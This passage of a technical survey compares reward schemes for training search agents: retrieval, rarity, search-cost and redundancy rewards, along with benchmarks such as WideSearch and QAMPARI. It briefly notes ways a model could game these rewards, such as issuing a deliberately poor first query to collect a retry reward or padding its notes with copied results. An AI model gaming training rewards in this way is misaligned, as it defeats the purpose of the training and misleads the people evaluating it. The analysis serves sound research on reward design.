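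SIGHT's 3-billion-parameter agent answered 37.3% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, using 1.71 searches per question. Search-R1, an earlier agent whose reward depends on the final answer, reached 32.4% with 2.18 searches. The bonus may have contributed little to these improvements, because SIGHT also changes how the trainer samples rollouts, and every version tested in the removal experiment keeps the bonus.

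*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards the model for trying another query after an unsuccessful search. It reports 46.88% accuracy, compared with 25% for a baseline. Menlo Research, which released the 3-billion-parameter model, says it uses repetition deliberately, while other methods try to avoid it. The gain is large, but the test may have been small, since 15 and 8 correct answers out of 32 would give these percentages.

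A retry reward also needs to depend on the result, or a model could send a poor first query on purpose and collect the reward for the second. With lists, it is also harder to decide which searches have failed. A search on Luzerne County that returns five municipalities has partly succeeded, although 70 are still missing.

*DeepDiver* (2025) describes agents trained with a reward for extra search calls. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model's average number of search rounds from 1.84 to 2.89 and its test score from 30.3 to 38.1. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size went from 1.75 rounds to 2.51. The baselines are the same models after supervised fine-tuning, so the comparisons include every effect of reinforcement learning and can't isolate the extra-search reward. The training reward also rose with the number of calls, but part of that correlation is automatic if the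 training reward includes the reward for extra calls.

Models can learn to search more without being rewarded for it. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent only for the correctness of its final answer. By step 50, almost every rollout used the search engine, even on questions the model could answer from memory. The share of searches made after the model had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. In the trained GRPO models they later tested, this share was lower, between 13% and 16%, perhaps because the test questions differed.

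The opposite happened on QAMPARI, where the GRPO agent that Shi and colleagues trained found little after its first turn. A reward for the final answer can therefore cause too much or too little searching, depending on the task. An extra reward for searching makes more sense when agents stop too early.

### Paying for what a search retrieves

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, pay equally for the answer and the evidence:

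reward = (exact match + share of the required documents retrieved) / 2

The answer part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The document part counts each required document once over the whole rollout, so retrieving it again adds no reward. A rollout gets 0.5 if it retrieves every required document but answers wrongly, or if it answers correctly from memory without retrieving any. It gets 1 if it retrieves every required document and answers correctly.

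Goel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several documents. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of required documents retrieved, averaged over eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Search-R1 | S3-R1, original questions only | S3-R1, with synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CofCA | 18.4 / 38.2 | 35.8 / 46.4 | 45.5 / 49.7 |
| MuSiQue | 25.4 / 53.8 | 31.7 / 60.5 | 34.5 / 61.9 |
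| 2Wiki | 33.8 / 73.1 | 47.5 / 77.7 | 51.9 / 83.8 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8 / 56.3 | 44.1 / 72.1 | 48.3 / 78.1 |

Both retrieval and answers improved on every benchmark. The middle column comes closest to testing the evidence reward, but that version also includes several changes that stabilise GRPO, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

Retrieval barely improved when each model had eight attempts to succeed. From Search-R1 to the middle version, the retrieved share went from 52.7% to 54.0% on CofCA, stayed at 69.9% on MuSiQue and fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on 2Wiki. Only HotpotQA gained at least two points. Training seems to have made good searches more reliable without greatly extending what the model could find. Long-tail answers often require extending what the model can find, because it may never have found them before.

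SIGHT also has a reward for evidence. After each search, the model writes a short note of what it found. If the final answer scores zero but the notes contain the correct answer, the rollout earns 0.2. A good final answer always earns more, so this reward creates no incentive to answer wrongly. Removing it lowered accuracy from 37.3% to 36.5% and searches per question from 1.71 to 1.50. The reward may keep the model searching slightly longer, but both changes are small. The reward doesn't penalise long notes, so copying every search result into them would raise the chance of earning it.

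Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, limit repeated rewards differently. Their agent answers questions that depend on earlier turns of a conversation. Its retrieval reward counts only its best query, scored by how well the retrieved passages match the correct answer. Ten queries that find the same answer earn no more than one query would. This works for a single answer but would be a poor rule for lists. If three searches found five, four and four municipalities, all different, the eight from the second and third searches would add nothing to the reward.

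### Names that never reach the final list

A user sees only the final response, so retrieving an answer is useful only if the model reports it. The full S3-R1 agent retrieved 78% of the required documents on HotpotQA but answered 48% of questions correctly. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since one missing document can make a question unanswerable, but they are consistent with many mistakes after retrieval.

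For a list, the gap is easier to calculate. If the model reports only names it has retrieved,

final recall = share of correct names retrieved × share of those names reported

Suppose a question has 13 answers. One rollout retrieves ten of them but lists only four. Its recall is 10/13 × 4/10 = 4/13, or 0.31. Another retrieves six and lists all six, so its recall is 6/13, or 0.46. Neither lists a wrong answer, so their F1 scores are 0.47 and 0.63.

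A reward like S3-R1's, with F1 in place of exact match, would reverse their ranking. The first rollout would earn (0.47 + 0.77)/2 = 0.62 and the second (0.63 + 0.46)/2 = 0.55. The first would score higher because it retrieved more, even though it gives the user fewer names. The SPADER-trained agent that made 34 calls also left out names it had retrieved.

A trainer could reward only names that appear in both the search results and the final list. The second rollout would then get a higher reward. But a model that had learned to find obscure townships, though not yet to report them, would get no credit for its progress, which is the problem retrieval rewards are meant to solve. One compromise is to reward retrieval early in training and then shift the reward to the final list. None of the studies here tests this on multi-answer questions.

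### When another search stops paying

Suppose the next search has a chance p of retrieving one new correct name. The name earns a reward w, and the search costs c. Another search raises the expected reward when

p × w > c, or p > c/w

If p only falls as the search continues, the best policy is to stop as soon as this condition fails. Suppose p is 0.8 for the first search and halves with each further search. With SPADER's formula and α = 1, a name that no other rollout finds earns w = 1 + β. The table shows how many searches are worth making at two costs, before discounting.

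| β | Reward w | Stop when p falls below, c = 0.3 | Searches | Stop when p falls below, c = 0.01 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.005 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.033 | 5 | 0.0011 | 10 |

A larger rarity weight delays stopping at either cost. In this example, raising β from 0 to 4 adds only two searches because the chance of success halves with each search. If it fell by a tenth each time instead, the same fivefold increase in reward would add about 15 searches.

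The additional searches can be worthwhile, since finding a rare name may justify several attempts, but this depends on whether the reward matches the name's value to the user. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.3 and any new name is worth 1 to the user. With β = 4, the model makes a third and a fourth search, which have chances of 0.2 and 0.1 of finding a new name. Measured by their value to the user, these searches lose 0.1 and 0.2 on average, even though they increase the expected training reward.

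In SPADER, another round lowers the reward mainly through the discount, which takes 0.06 from the reward for a list with an F1 of 0.60. On a question with 13 answers, a name with no other finder adds 0.38, so another round is worthwhile if it finds at least 0.16 such names on average, leaving aside any improvement in F1. On the Luzerne County question, which has 75 answers, such a name adds only 5/75, or 0.067, so the round has to find 0.9 of them. Dividing the reward by the length of the answer key makes each find worth less on long lists, while the discount stays the same. Each round may also find more names on a long list, which would offset some of this.

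### Charging for searches

Increasing c is the most direct way to reduce unnecessary searching, but it can also suppress useful searches. When Tang and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on search calls, accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches fell sharply. A fixed penalty treats the search that finds the answer the same as a useless repeat, so the model can reliably avoid the penalty by not searching at all.

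The cost can also rise as the search continues. In *PiCA* (2026), the first two steps are free. From step 3 onwards, the cost of step t is

u × g^(t − 3)

where u is at most 0.5 and g is between 1 and 1.5. With u = 0.1 and g = 1.5, steps 3 to 6 cost 0.10, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.34. The purpose is to prevent a model from collecting step rewards by prolonging its search. Such a schedule suits questions that usually need two or three searches. On a question with 75 answers, the sixth search may be as productive as the second, yet it costs far more.

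### Paying only for new information

*StepSearch* (2025) bases the reward for each search on what it adds:

step reward = information gain − redundancy penalty

The trainer has a set of documents that contain the facts needed for the answer. After each search, it measures how closely the results match each of these documents. Only an improvement on the best earlier match counts as a gain, and the trainer averages the gains over all the documents.

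Suppose a question needs two documents. The first search matches them with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, for an average gain of 0.35. The second search scores 0.5 and 0.7. The first document gains nothing because 0.5 is below its earlier score, and the second document gains 0.6, so the average gain is 0.30. Repeating the second search brings no gain, and any redundancy penalty makes its reward negative.

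In Shi and colleagues' experiments, StepSearch kept finding new entities after the first turn, so a redundancy penalty doesn't necessarily stop an agent from searching for more items on a list.

The penalty's effect on waste is less clear. Tang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions of several agents and counted a search as redundant if the agent already had enough evidence. They found that 24.3% of StepSearch's searches were redundant, compared with 15.4% for an agent trained with GRPO on the final answer. But StepSearch made only 1.69 searches per question, compared with 2.94 for the GRPO agent, so multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.41 redundant searches per question for StepSearch and 0.45 for the GRPO agent. StepSearch was also less accurate, at 47.6% compared with 50.2%.

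*IG-Search* (2026) compares the information gained from the actual search results with the gain from random ones, which should prevent the model from earning credit just for adding text. The trainer uses the gain to adjust the GRPO advantages for each search.

The trainer can also interrupt repetition during a rollout. In SIGHT, if a query is too similar to an earlier one, the trainer inserts a hint to try different words or another perspective. Two other kinds of hint respond to uninformative results and important evidence. The trainer leaves the hints out when it updates the model, so that the model learns to act without them. Removing all three kinds lowered accuracy from 37.3% to 35.7% and raised searches per question from 1.71 to 2.03, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the repetition hint from that of the others.

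### SAAS: charging only beyond the fewest that sufficed

SAAS estimates how many searches a question needs from the group's own rollouts. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without a search engine and four with one. The charge depends on the results:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of those is correct but at least one attempt with search is, only searches beyond the minimum cost 0.05 each. The minimum is the fewest searches in any correct attempt with search.
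- Otherwise, searches are free.

The search penalty applies only to completely correct answers, so searching less never raises the reward for a wrong answer. The penalty starts only after accuracy on held-out questions stops improving.

Suppose a question needs a search, and all four rollouts with search are correct after one, two, two and three searches. The minimum is one, and each extra search lowers the reward by 0.05, so the rewards are 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The small penalty has a strong effect because it is the only difference between the rollouts' rewards.

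Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with GRPO on seven benchmarks. Each cell gives average accuracy and searches per question.

| Model | GRPO | SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% / 2.26 | 45.8% / 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% / 2.94 | 48.7% / 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% / 2.21 | 52.8% / 1.25 |

SAAS cut the number of searches by roughly half or more and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points, so Tang and colleagues' claim that accuracy is maintained is nearly true on average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, though, most of the loss came from questions that need several pieces of evidence. Its accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2Wiki and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but hardly changed on the three benchmarks whose questions usually need only one piece.

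The method doesn't transfer directly to lists. A response to a multi-answer question is rarely complete and free of errors, so the penalty would almost never apply. Applying it to any list with an F1 of at least 0.5 could outweigh the benefit of useful searches. Suppose a question has 13 answers. One rollout searches once and lists six correct names, for an F1 of 0.63. Another searches four times and lists eight correct names, for an F1 of 0.76. The minimum is one search, so the second rollout receives a penalty of 0.15 for its three extra searches. Its reward falls to 0.61, below the first rollout's 0.63, although it found two more correct names.

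A better version for lists would compare a rollout only with others that found at least as many correct names. Suppose a rollout found eight correct names in four searches. If another rollout found eight in three, the first would be penalized for one extra search. If no other rollout found at least eight, it would receive no penalty.

### Why a low search count can mislead

SPADER's results already suggested that an agent can use few searches per name because it stops early. For example, if one agent finds five of 13 names in one search and another finds nine in four searches, the first uses 0.20 searches per name and the second 0.44. The first appears more than twice as efficient, although it finds four fewer names.

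In SAAS's ablation experiment, Tang and colleagues penalized searches from the start of training. The 3-billion-parameter model then made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. They conclude that the model learned to avoid searching before it had learned to use the results.

The difference is larger on harder questions. In *InfoAgent*, a separate team from A²Search's (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on worked examples of long web searches. One version learned from examples with fewer than ten tool calls (searches or requests to open a web page), and the other learned from longer examples.

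| Benchmark | Accuracy / calls, short examples | Accuracy / calls, long examples |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 2.8% / 8.8 | 7.1% / 37.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 5.9% / 4.0 | 15.6% / 33.1 |
| WebWalkerQA | 36.2% / 5.6 | 47.2% / 24.1 |

The model trained on short examples made far fewer calls and did worse on every benchmark. But making many calls doesn't guarantee good searching. On BrowseComp, the model trained on long examples filled its 32,000-token context on 80% of questions and had to answer with the information it had. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a few short examples to limit this.

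The value of a search call also depends on the tool. The researchers trained one agent with a basic Wikipedia search engine, then tested it on BrowseComp with that engine and with their own web search and browsing tool. The agent made 18.1 calls per question with the Wikipedia engine and 20.0 with the web tool, but its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 6.7%.

Counting repeated queries measures redundancy within a search more directly. Two models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that had not first been trained on the worked examples made fewer calls than the one that had, but repeated queries more often. The model trained on the examples repeated queries less as reinforcement learning went on, even though the reward did not penalize repetition.

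## Measuring whether rare answers were found

A rarity bonus succeeds if the trained model gives users more long-tail answers without adding many wrong names. A convincing test would group answers by popularity and report recall and precision for each group, along with the number of searches and the variation between training runs. Shi and colleagues report averages over all answers, so SPADER's results don't show whether the bonus succeeds.

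### Recall and precision by popularity

The bands need a measure of popularity that doesn't depend on the models being tested, so finder counts can't be used. A researcher could instead count the Wikipedia pages that link to each answer's page. Links are safer than mentions of a name because the same name may refer to something else.

Precision within a band is the share of answers in that band that are correct, so wrong answers need a band too. A real but wrong place goes into the band that matches its link count. An invented township has no links, so it goes into the rarest band, where it lowers precision.

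The next table uses an invented question with five common and five rare answers. It compares a model trained without a bonus to three possible results of adding one.

| Measure | No bonus | More common answers | More rare answers | More rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answers found | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Rare answers found | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Wrong names, common / rare | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
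| F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recall of rare answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision among rare names | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.67 in both the second and third columns, but only the third has the intended effect. Recall by band distinguishes these two cases, but not the third column from the fourth, where the model finds the same three rare answers by listing eight rare names, most of them wrong.

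Shi and colleagues calculate F1 for each question and then average over questions, so the Luzerne County question counts as much as a question with five answers. This keeps a few long lists from dominating the average, but each Luzerne township then counts only one-fifteenth as much toward average recall as a name on a five-answer list. Long lists probably contain the most long-tail answers. A test could therefore report recall by band both averaged over questions and pooled over all names.

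The number of distinct answers found after each turn doesn't separate common from rare answers either. But Shi and colleagues have released their code and model weights, so another team could group the trained agent's answers by rarity without retraining it. To isolate the bonus's effect, that team would also need an agent trained without the bonus, preferably one given a higher flat reward for each answer it finds.

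The agents should also have the same search budget. If one finds more rare answers with 30 searches than another does with 10, the extra searching may explain the difference. Plotting the recall of rare answers against the number of searches would show whether the bonus made the searches more effective or only led the agent to search more.

Training runs also vary by chance. The accuracies of the three runs of a small search agent, which ranged from 26.4% to 31.8%, have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If F1 varied that much for SPADER and StepSearch, the difference between their averages over three runs each would have a standard error of 2.8 × √(2/3), or about 2.3 points. SPADER's lead on QAMPARI with Qwen3-8B was 2.6 points, and each method would need about nine runs for a lead of that size to be twice its standard error. Recall of rare answers may vary even more because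 it depends on fewer names.

### Correct answers missing from the key

An incomplete answer key can hide the improvement a rarity bonus is meant to produce. For example, a question might have 16 correct answers, eight common and eight rare, and a key that omits three of the rare ones. One agent lists the eight common answers. A second agent lists the same eight and four rare ones, but gets credit for only two of the rare ones because the key omits the other two.

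| Agent | F1 with the incomplete key | F1 with a complete key |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Common answers and four rare ones | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The second agent's F1 is actually 0.19 higher than the first agent's, but only 0.04 higher when measured against the incomplete key. If the second agent had added only the three rare answers that the key omits, its measured F1 would have fallen to 0.67, below the first agent's.

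The way QAMPARI was built probably made such omissions more common among obscure answers. Amouyal and colleagues started from lists of entities in Wikidata and looked for a Wikipedia sentence to support each one. A language model then checked whether that sentence, with the two before it, implied the answer. In a manual analysis, this check removed 70% of the false matches and 7.5% of the correct ones. The researchers kept a question if at least 80% of its answers passed, and its key contains only the answers that passed. A list of 25 entities could become a key of 20, and an agent that named one of the other five would lose precision for a correct answer. An obscure entity with a short Wikipedia page has fewer sentences that could pass.

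Crowdworkers then checked the answers in the development and test keys and accepted 96.6% of them. This shows that most of the listed answers are correct, but it doesn't show whether the keys are complete, because the workers saw only answers already in them. The workers also had to judge from running text and ignore tables and infoboxes. The training keys, which determined SPADER's search rewards, didn't go through this check.

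Amouyal and colleagues' search for missing answers, which found about three per question in 12 minutes, probably missed some. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had ten people each fill in two large tables of facts, with any tools and as much time as they wanted. Only 20% of the tables had no errors, and average F1 over the individual cells was 82.4%. Those tables are much larger than a typical QAMPARI key, but the result suggests that one careful person is not enough to confirm that a key is complete.

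The figure of three missing answers applies only to QAMPARI. Shi and colleagues describe QUEST's answer sets as exhaustive, but the sets come from Wikipedia categories, so they would omit any page that editors forgot to categorise, and editors probably pay less attention to obscure pages. When a query subtracts one category from another, a forgotten label can also add a wrong answer to the key. For the query about films set in Rome but not shot there, a film set and shot in Rome would count as correct if its page lacked the filming-location label.

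A researcher could reduce the problem by collecting every name that the agents gave but the key lacks, then having people check those names without knowing which agent gave them. This would correct each agent's precision. Measured recall would still be too high if there were correct answers that all the agents missed.

### One answer under several names

Exact matching penalises an unlisted alias twice. The alias counts as a wrong answer, which lowers precision, and the entry it should have matched counts as missing, which lowers recall. If an agent gives all ten answers to a question but writes two of them using aliases the answer key doesn't list, precision, recall and F1 all fall from 1 to 0.8.

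These errors can distort a comparison between bands. The grader seems to have accepted only townships on the Luzerne County question, so an agent that replaced ten correct cities and boroughs with ten correct townships would gain ten matches without giving the user any more correct names. On other questions the bias could favour common answers, because a famous person or place is more likely to have a full list of aliases.

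Wong and colleagues match names by meaning instead. Their grader uses GPT-4.1 to pair each name in a response with an entry in the key if the two refer to the same thing. In their sample output, the model pairs "doubao-1.6" with "Seed-Thinking v1.6", a match that comparing spellings would miss. They tested four language models as judges on 200 responses, and the models agreed with human graders on 97.8% to 98.3% of individual cells. This is good evidence that the overall scores are reliable, but weaker evidence that rare answers are graded correctly, because the remaining errors, about 2% of cells, may be concentrated among names that the judge has little information about.

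### One response, several responses, and variety

The studies in the earlier sections measure three things: how much one response covers, how much several responses cover together, and how much the responses differ. The next table compares these measures for three invented models, each responding four times to a question with 12 correct answers.

- The steady model gives the same eight correct names every time.
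- The varied model gives three correct names every time and two more that appear in no other response.
- The inventive model gives five made-up names, different each time.

| Measure | Steady | Varied | Inventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of one response | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Distinct correct answers in four responses | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| pass@4, if one correct name is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pass@4, if the list must be complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
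| Average difference between two lists | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

The last row is the fraction of distinct names across two lists that appear in only one of them. It is highest for the model with no correct answers because it doesn't measure correctness. NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses has the same limitation.

Pass@k suits mathematics and code, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. It is a poor measure for lists, which can be partly correct, because a loose definition of success is easy to meet and a strict one is almost impossible. The number of distinct correct answers across responses is more informative, but it can greatly overstate what a user sees. If a model lists a certain township in 5% of its responses, a user who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing it, but at least one of 16 responses will include it 56% of the time, and at least one of 128 almost always will.

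For a rarity bonus, it would help to report two measures for the rare band: recall per response and the number of distinct correct answers across responses. If only the second rises, the model has learned to explore but doesn't yet give each user a fuller list.

### WideSearch

WideSearch, first released in August 2025, comes closer than QAMPARI to the long lists people want from a search agent. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and the answer to each is a table. One task is to list every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows. On average, human annotators needed 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

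The grader first matches rows by an identifying column, such as the concert date, which reveals missing and extra rows. It then compares the matched rows cell by cell and calculates three scores:

- Item F1 counts individual cells.
- Row F1 counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is correct.
- Success requires the whole table to be correct, with nothing missing and nothing added.

For example, suppose the correct table has ten rows and four columns. A response has nine rows, one of which doesn't belong, and four of the other eight have one wrong cell each. The response has 28 correct cells out of 36, and the correct table has 40 cells, so item precision is 0.78, item recall is 0.70 and item F1 is 0.74. Only four rows are entirely correct, so row F1 is 0.42. The success score is 0.

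Omitting a row lowers item recall because every cell in it counts as missed, while adding an extra row lowers precision. A response that isn't a valid table or has the wrong columns scores zero regardless of its content, so a low score can come from poor formatting as well as poor searching.

Of the systems that Wong and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest success rate, 5.1%, when a main agent divided the work among several subagents. Its item F1 was 57.3%, its precision 67.2% and its recall 54.5%. Recall was lower than precision for every system tested, so omissions were the larger problem. None of these three scores measures coverage of names alone, because item F1 also depends on the other columns. Recall on just the identifying column would measure it, and the grader already does the matching needed to calculate that.

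Wong and colleagues also ran one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each task and kept its best score. Item F1 came close to 80%, but the model produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of tasks. With a success rate of about 1.1% per attempt, 128 independent attempts would produce at least one perfect table for 76% of tasks if all tasks were equally hard. The much lower result suggests that the successes were concentrated on a few tasks. Picking the best attempt also requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have. Wong and colleagues didn't merge the attempts, so the results don't show how many distinct correct entries the 128 attempts found together.

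### DeepSearchQA and results from 2026

DeepSearchQA, which Google released in December 2025, requires both long lists of answers and harder searching. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo et al., 2026) describes it as 900 human-written questions from 17 fields, each with a set of answers that an agent can find only through a chain of dependent searches. The agent also has to recognise duplicates and decide when to stop searching.

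Dou and colleagues score answer lists by F1, which penalises omissions and false entries almost equally when a list is nearly right. If a question has ten correct answers, leaving one out gives an F1 of 0.947 and adding a wrong one to the full list gives 0.952. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one gives 0.90.

Their October 2026 paper includes the following scores, in percent. FALCA-4B is their own agent, based on Qwen3.5-4B. It uses checking agents to look for evidence against each proposed answer.

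| System | WideSearch, English tasks (item F1) | DeepSearchQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with checking agents | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with checking agents | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| FALCA-4B | 65.8 | 70.8 |

The best English item F1 in Wong and colleagues' 2025 tests was 67.2%, so Opus 4.6's 77.5% is a clear improvement. The table doesn't include the newest models available in October 2026, so the best current scores may be higher.

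The software around a model can affect its score more than the model itself. Qwen3.5-9B's WideSearch score rose from 17.5% to 67.2% when Dou and colleagues added the checking agents, while its DeepSearchQA score hardly changed. The 17.5% is far below the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's score, perhaps because the larger model often failed to produce a valid table. With the same checking agents, the trained FALCA-4B scored only 1.5 points more than the untrained model on WideSearch, but 7.5 points more on DeepSearchQA.

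A list can have a very high F1 and still have poor recall of rare answers. If every name in a list is correct and F1 is 0.933, recall is 0.933/(2 − 0.933), or 0.87. The list omits about one answer in eight, and the omitted answers could all be rare. Dou and colleagues don't report recall by answer popularity.

FALCA's training doesn't include a rarity bonus. Its rewards depend on whether the final answer is correct, whether each stage of the search reaches a required intermediate answer, and how useful a language model judges each action to be. The companies behind the closed models in the table don't publish enough detail about their training rewards to tell whether any of them used a rarity bonus.

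### WideSeek-R1: training for long tables

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3-4B, for this kind of task. A lead agent divides the question into parts and sends them to as many as ten subagents at a time, which search in parallel. The lead agent and subagents all use the same model. Half of the training questions asked for tables, and the rest were ordinary search questions. They trained the model for 150 steps with a version of GRPO and gave every agent in a rollout the same advantage.

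The reward was item F1 plus 0.1 for a valid table and 0.05 for using the browsing tool at least once, minus up to 0.1 for excessive length. It had no rarity bonus.

| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one agent, untrained | 20.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, one agent, trained | 28.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, several agents, untrained | 31.2% | 8.4% | 0% |
| WideSeek-R1, several agents, trained | 40.0% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
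| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 41.3% | 20.7% | 0.4% |

These WideSearch scores are averages of four attempts at each task, which reduces sampling noise. But all four attempts use the same trained model, so the averages don't show how much the results would vary if Xu and colleagues repeated the training.

WideSeek-R1 almost matched the item F1 of DeepSeek-R1, a model with nearly 170 times as many parameters. Training raised its item F1 by 8.8 points compared with the same agents before training. It also raised the average number of searches from 23 to 84 and pages opened from 12 to 74, or about 4.5 times as many tool calls in total. Some of the gain may therefore come from making more calls rather than better ones. Extra searching doesn't always help, though, since the untrained system's score fell when the number of subagents rose to ten.

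The training keys may have the same gap as QAMPARI's. Xu and colleagues built 20,000 table questions by having Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and discarding questions where the two answers agreed on less than 90% of cells. This removes many errors, but two answers from the same model can leave out the same obscure rows and still agree. The filter probably also discards some questions with many obscure answers, because two attempts are most likely to differ on such answers. A rarity bonus added to this training would then have fewer rare answers to reward.
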